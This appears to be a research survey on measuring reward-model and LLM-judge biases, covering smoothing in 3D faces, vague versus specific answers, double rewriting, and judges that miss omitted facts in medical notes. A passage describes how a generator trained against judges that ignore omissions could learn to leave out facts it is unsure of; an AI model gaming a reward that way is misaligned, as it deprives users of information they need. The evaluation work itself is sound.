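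The training data may have encouraged the smoothing. To every pair of faces, Moore and colleagues added a clean face from near the centre of the generator's range and automatically ranked it above the other two. Two of every three training comparisons therefore favoured a nearly average face, and averages tend to be smooth. Among the untuned generator's faces, the reward model scored the average face highest (17.9, against 2.8 for faces at full variety).

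Moore and colleagues show that in at least 93% of cases, the tuned face shape was still closer to its own starting shape than to the average, so tuning didn't simply turn every face into the average one. This doesn't rule out smoothing, because a face can keep its individual proportions and still lose fine surface detail.

Two other reward models, which score rendered views instead of density, were also inconclusive. One scored the tuned version higher for 77 of 100 faces, and the other for only 39.

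3D scans of real people's faces would supply the missing reference. A tester could fit the generator, before and after tuning, to photographs of the scanned people and compare both shapes with the scans. If tuning reduced the error against the scans and kept the detail gain steady, the 74.4% would reflect better shapes. If the detail gain fell but the error didn't, people would have been choosing smoothness.

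## Applying the test to written answers

Many reward models score written answers, which can also be smoothed. Smoothing in text means replacing specific, checkable statements with general ones, which loses information without adding anything false. For example, "The train leaves at 9.14" can become "the train leaves in the morning".

Vagueness is sometimes the better choice. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) describes a way of training language models to make a claim more general when they are unsure of it, so their answers are less specific but more often true. A rater who prefers "in the morning" to a specific time is rewarding accuracy if that time is wrong, and shows a smoothing bias only if it is right.

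In written answers, noise corresponds to clutter, which is irrelevant or clumsy material that leaves the facts intact, and invented detail corresponds to a false specific, such as a made-up departure time of 9.41.

### One answer in three versions

Suppose someone asks how to wash a woollen jumper. The reference is the care label, which gives five instructions: wash by hand, keep the water at or below 30 °C, use wool detergent, don't wring, and dry flat.

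| Version | Text | Facts kept | False statements | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Wash the jumper by hand at no more than 30 °C with wool detergent. Don't wring it, and dry it flat. | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Vague | Wash the jumper by hand at a safe temperature with a suitable detergent. Handle it carefully, and dry it flat. | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Cluttered | Wash the jumper, which is a garment, by hand at no more than 30 °C with wool detergent. As for wringing, don't wring it, and dry it flat. Many people own jumpers. | 5 | 0 | 31 |

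The original and the vague version make a good pair because they have the same length and sentence structure and differ only in three facts. The vague and cluttered versions are a poor pair, because a rater might choose the vague one because it is shorter. The tester can lengthen the vague version to 31 words by adding more generalities, and should keep the formatting and tone the same. But for a fair match, losing the three facts would also have to be as bad as adding the 11 words, and no measurement can establish that.

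### Why omission and falsehood have no common unit

Blur and noise both change pixel values, so mean squared error measures them in the same units and simply adds them. Text has no such measure. The nearest thing is a score based on claims. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, describe one from RAGAS, a widely used evaluation library. A language model splits the answer and the reference into single claims and checks them against each other. Precision and recall work as they did for wireframes, with claims in place of edges, so unsupported claims lower precision and missing ones lower recall. The score combines the two as

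F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the cluttered answer contains two claims that aren't on the label: that a jumper is a garment and that many people own one. A fourth answer copies the original but gives the temperature as 60 °C.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Cluttered | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Original with 60 °C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

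The answer that could ruin the jumper scores far above the vague one and almost as high as the cluttered one. A tester would have to add five or six more irrelevant claims to the cluttered answer to lower its score to the vague one's. These results depend on the formula giving precision and recall equal weight. Different weights would change that number of claims, and the right weights depend on the reader. Someone with the label to hand can look up a missing temperature, but someone who has read "60 °C" may see no reason to check. In advice about medicines, leaving out a dangerous interaction could do more harm than getting a minor fact wrong.

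Some developers settle the matter by rule. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a rule for building preference pairs of answers to legal questions. When the source documents contain the answer, the rule compares two attempted answers first on whether the documents support them, then on correctness and only then on completeness, so no amount of missing information can outweigh an unsupported claim. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal work, uses fixed deductions. Vague questioning of a client loses 3 points each time, up to 6, while stating speculation as fact loses every point. Either rule is reasonable, but a tester who used it to match pairs would be measuring raters against that rule.

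The two-series test needs no match because it compares every damaged version with the original. The tester makes a growing number of facts vague in one series and adds a growing amount of clutter in the other. The tester can then express the exchange rate in natural units, such as the number of extra words that lowers the win rate as much as making one fact vague.

Gharsallah and colleagues provide a method for making a third series, in which the specifics are false. A language model ranks the facts in a correct answer by importance, and the program divides them into four groups of mixed importance. It then falsifies one group after another, so that "July 4, 1776" becomes "August 5, 1776" and later "August 5, 1781". A tester could make the vague series from the same groups by replacing each fact with a generality. Both series would then damage the same facts in the same order, so any difference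 between the curves would come from the kind of damage.

### Vague answers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) report the most direct published test of vagueness in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They tested five features of answers that reward models might overvalue: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For vagueness they used 100 questions about research on language technology, 78 written by people and 22 generated. They chose scientific questions because these call for precise answers.

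GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer as a broad overview that touched on more topics without explaining them. It then rewrote the overview to be precise and concrete, going deeper into the most relevant topic at about the same length. The test compared these two rewrites. Because the questions needed specialist knowledge, three of the researchers judged every pair, and the majority decided.

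Four reward models trained on the Skywork preference data chose the vague version about 61% of the time on average, while people chose it in fewer than half of the pairs. The models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of cases. Three general-purpose language models asked to pick the better answer also favoured vague answers much more than people did.

The evidence for a gap between models and people is stronger than the evidence that the models prefer vagueness. With only 100 questions, the 95% interval for 61% runs from about 51% to 71%. The human judgements also have limits. The judges had set out to study vagueness as a fault, which may have made them stricter than ordinary annotators, and they were unanimous on only 56 of the 98 pairs with a clear majority.

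The vague versions also differed from the precise ones in ways other than level of detail. The rewriting instruction asked for a wider range of topics, so a reward model might have been favouring breadth. In the published example, the vague answer is a series of labelled topics, while the precise one is continuous prose. Elsewhere in the study, models chose the more structured version of an answer 89.5% of the time, so formatting could explain some of the apparent preference for vagueness. Replacing facts within otherwise identical sentences, as in the jumper example, would rule out both explanations.

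To look for the source of the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Those imbalances could have taught the models to favour lists and jargon. Vagueness correlated with people's choices about as much in the training data as in the controlled pairs, where people mostly preferred the precise answer, so the labels don't appear to explain the models' preference for vague answers. That preference may have come from something that accompanies vagueness, such as breadth or formatting, or from the language models on which the reward models were built.

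The correction worked well on the study's own pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer was vague and had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vague, leaving the chosen one unchanged. They then trained the reward models further on 1,000 such pairs. The rate at which the models chose vague answers fell by 29.8 percentage points (95% interval 16.5 to 43.2), and their disagreement with people fell by 22.7 points (9.4 to 36.0). Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

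The same rewriting instruction produced both the training and test pairs, though, so the models may have learned to recognise that style of vagueness and may overlook others. A correction can also go too far. For lists and flattery, where the models hadn't been more biased than people, the same method slightly increased the models' average disagreement with people. With vagueness, overcorrection could produce a reward model that favours any specific number, true or false, and RewardBench is too coarse to rule that out.

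### Rewriting twice

A language model asked to change one feature of a text usually changes others. It corrects spelling, tidies the layout and shifts the tone, and a reward model may respond to any of these. The method of rewriting twice comes from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), which compares the first rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite. Both texts have been through the language model, so its habitual changes should cancel out.

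One of their examples is a film review that began with "It" and was full of typos. They asked GPT-4o to make it start with a consonant, and then with a vowel again.

| Version | First letter | Typing errors | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Vowel | Many | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | Consonant | None | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Vowel | None | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that an opening consonant adds 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Reber and colleagues repeated this on many reviews, adding typing errors only to those that started with a vowel. As they added more errors, the single-rewrite estimate drifted further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. Their method also gave much smaller estimates of length's effect on leading reward models than a plain comparison of long and short answers did.

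The method provably works under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must be the same whether the rewrite adds or removes the feature under test, and they must add the same amount to the score whether or not the text has that feature.

The first assumption is harder to meet for vagueness. A program can make an answer vague by removing facts, but it needs a source of facts to make the answer specific again. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' procedure, GPT-4o wrote the precise version from the vague one, so it supplied the added details, and some may have been wrong. A reward model that scored the vague version of such a pair higher could have done so because the precise version contained a false claim.

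A tester can avoid this problem by making both versions directly from the original. The tester tells the program to write one paraphrase that keeps every fact on a list, and another that makes some of those facts more general. Both versions then show the program's writing habits, and the tester can check each against the list.

### Credit for a "rather than" clause

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller, more tightly controlled test in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, while studying why "rather than" has become so common in research papers. They took 424 sentences containing the phrase and made two altered versions of each. One left out the "rather than" clause, and the other replaced it with a clause of nearly the same length that made no contrast. Four reward models then scored each version as a reply to a request for the paper's next sentence.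 The table shows the average difference in reward.

| Reward model | Original minus shortened | Replacement minus shortened | Original minus replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.33 | 1.13 |

The replacement clause alone produced between 54% and 70% of the gain, so most of the gain came from adding text. The original still scored higher than the replacement in about 70% of sentences, so the clause's wording or content affected these models' scores beyond its length. With one replacement per sentence, the test can't separate the effect of the contrast from the effect of what the clause said. All four models also belong to one family.

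Human labels may have encouraged the habit. In two human-labelled preference datasets, answers containing "rather than" had 37% and 24% higher odds of being chosen after allowing for length, though they may have been better in other ways. *Not X, but When* (2026) reports a similar preference in Mandarin. Several automatic evaluators scored "not X, but Y" above a version that kept only Y, even where the correction was optional.

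These models rewarded added material, some of which readers found annoying, so the results are evidence against a general preference for plainer text. But added material doesn't always raise the score. In an example from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), which used a question about the capital of Italy, a reward model scored the single word "Rome" higher than correct answers with additions before or after it.

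### Tests that delete true details

In the largest recent deletion test, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied notes that AI systems write from recordings of medical consultations. They made 293 pairs in which one note lacked a fact from the consultation and 202 in which one note had an added or altered fact. They tested eight versions of a judge, a language model that reads the transcript and assesses a note. The table shows how often the judge scored the flawed note below the correct one, with ties counted as half.

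| Judge's instructions | Added or altered fact | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the transcript supports the note | 88–94% | 50–58% |
| Also check for missing information | 79–94% | 54–63% |

The first row is not a serious failing, since an incomplete note can still be faithful to the transcript. The second row is more worrying, because these judges had the transcript and were told to look for gaps. In two of the designs, a judge from a different model family showed the same weakness.

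Figures near 50% indicate that the judges were indifferent to missing facts, with no sign that they preferred incomplete notes. Indifference can still favour omission in training, because if a judge penalises false statements but ignores missing facts, the safest policy for a generator is to leave out every fact it is unsure of. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the vagueness bias has a similar origin, since raters find vague statements harder to prove wrong.

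Deleting a fact cleanly was hard. About a third of the facts appeared more than once in a note, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed Fox and colleagues' checks. In most of the failures, the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. The best of the eight judges ranked the pair correctly 69% of the time when the fact was wholly gone and 53% when another statement of it survived. The lower accuracy is partly justified, because a reader could still find the fact.

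Missing facts also vary in importance, and graders can disagree about how important each one is. Two leading language models that graded the same details agreed barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models, using a written rubric, reached 0.66. A tester who counts lost facts should therefore first grade their importance with a rubric.

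Two other tests found the same imbalance outside medicine. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), language models reviewed lists of acceptable answers after researchers either added two wrong entries or deleted two valid ones. A mid-sized model caught 86% of the wrong entries but only 15% of the deletions. A larger one caught 38% of the deletions but also proposed more than five unsupported additions per correct list. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), judges passed 78–99% of worked solutions that lacked a required step. This evidence is weaker because the judges had to decide whether the answer followed, and a reader can often infer a missing step.

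All of these judges were general language models following instructions. A reward model trained on people's choices might behave differently, and could have the opposite fault. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for biases including "concreteness", a preference for answers with specific details such as numbers and technical terms. Running both the vague and the false series through one reward model would show which fault it has.

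Fox and colleagues improved detection by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. This flagged 24.6% of the incomplete notes and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that followed the same steps flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both versions still missed most of the incomplete notes, but giving annotators a similar list of facts to look for might improve preference labels, since an answer doesn't show what it has left out.

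It is less certain whether people share the judges' blind spot. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, concludes from simulation studies that clinicians may find omissions particularly hard to spot. Those clinicians were checking for errors. An annotator comparing two answers to an unfamiliar question without a reference is even less likely to notice that the vaguer one has lost something.
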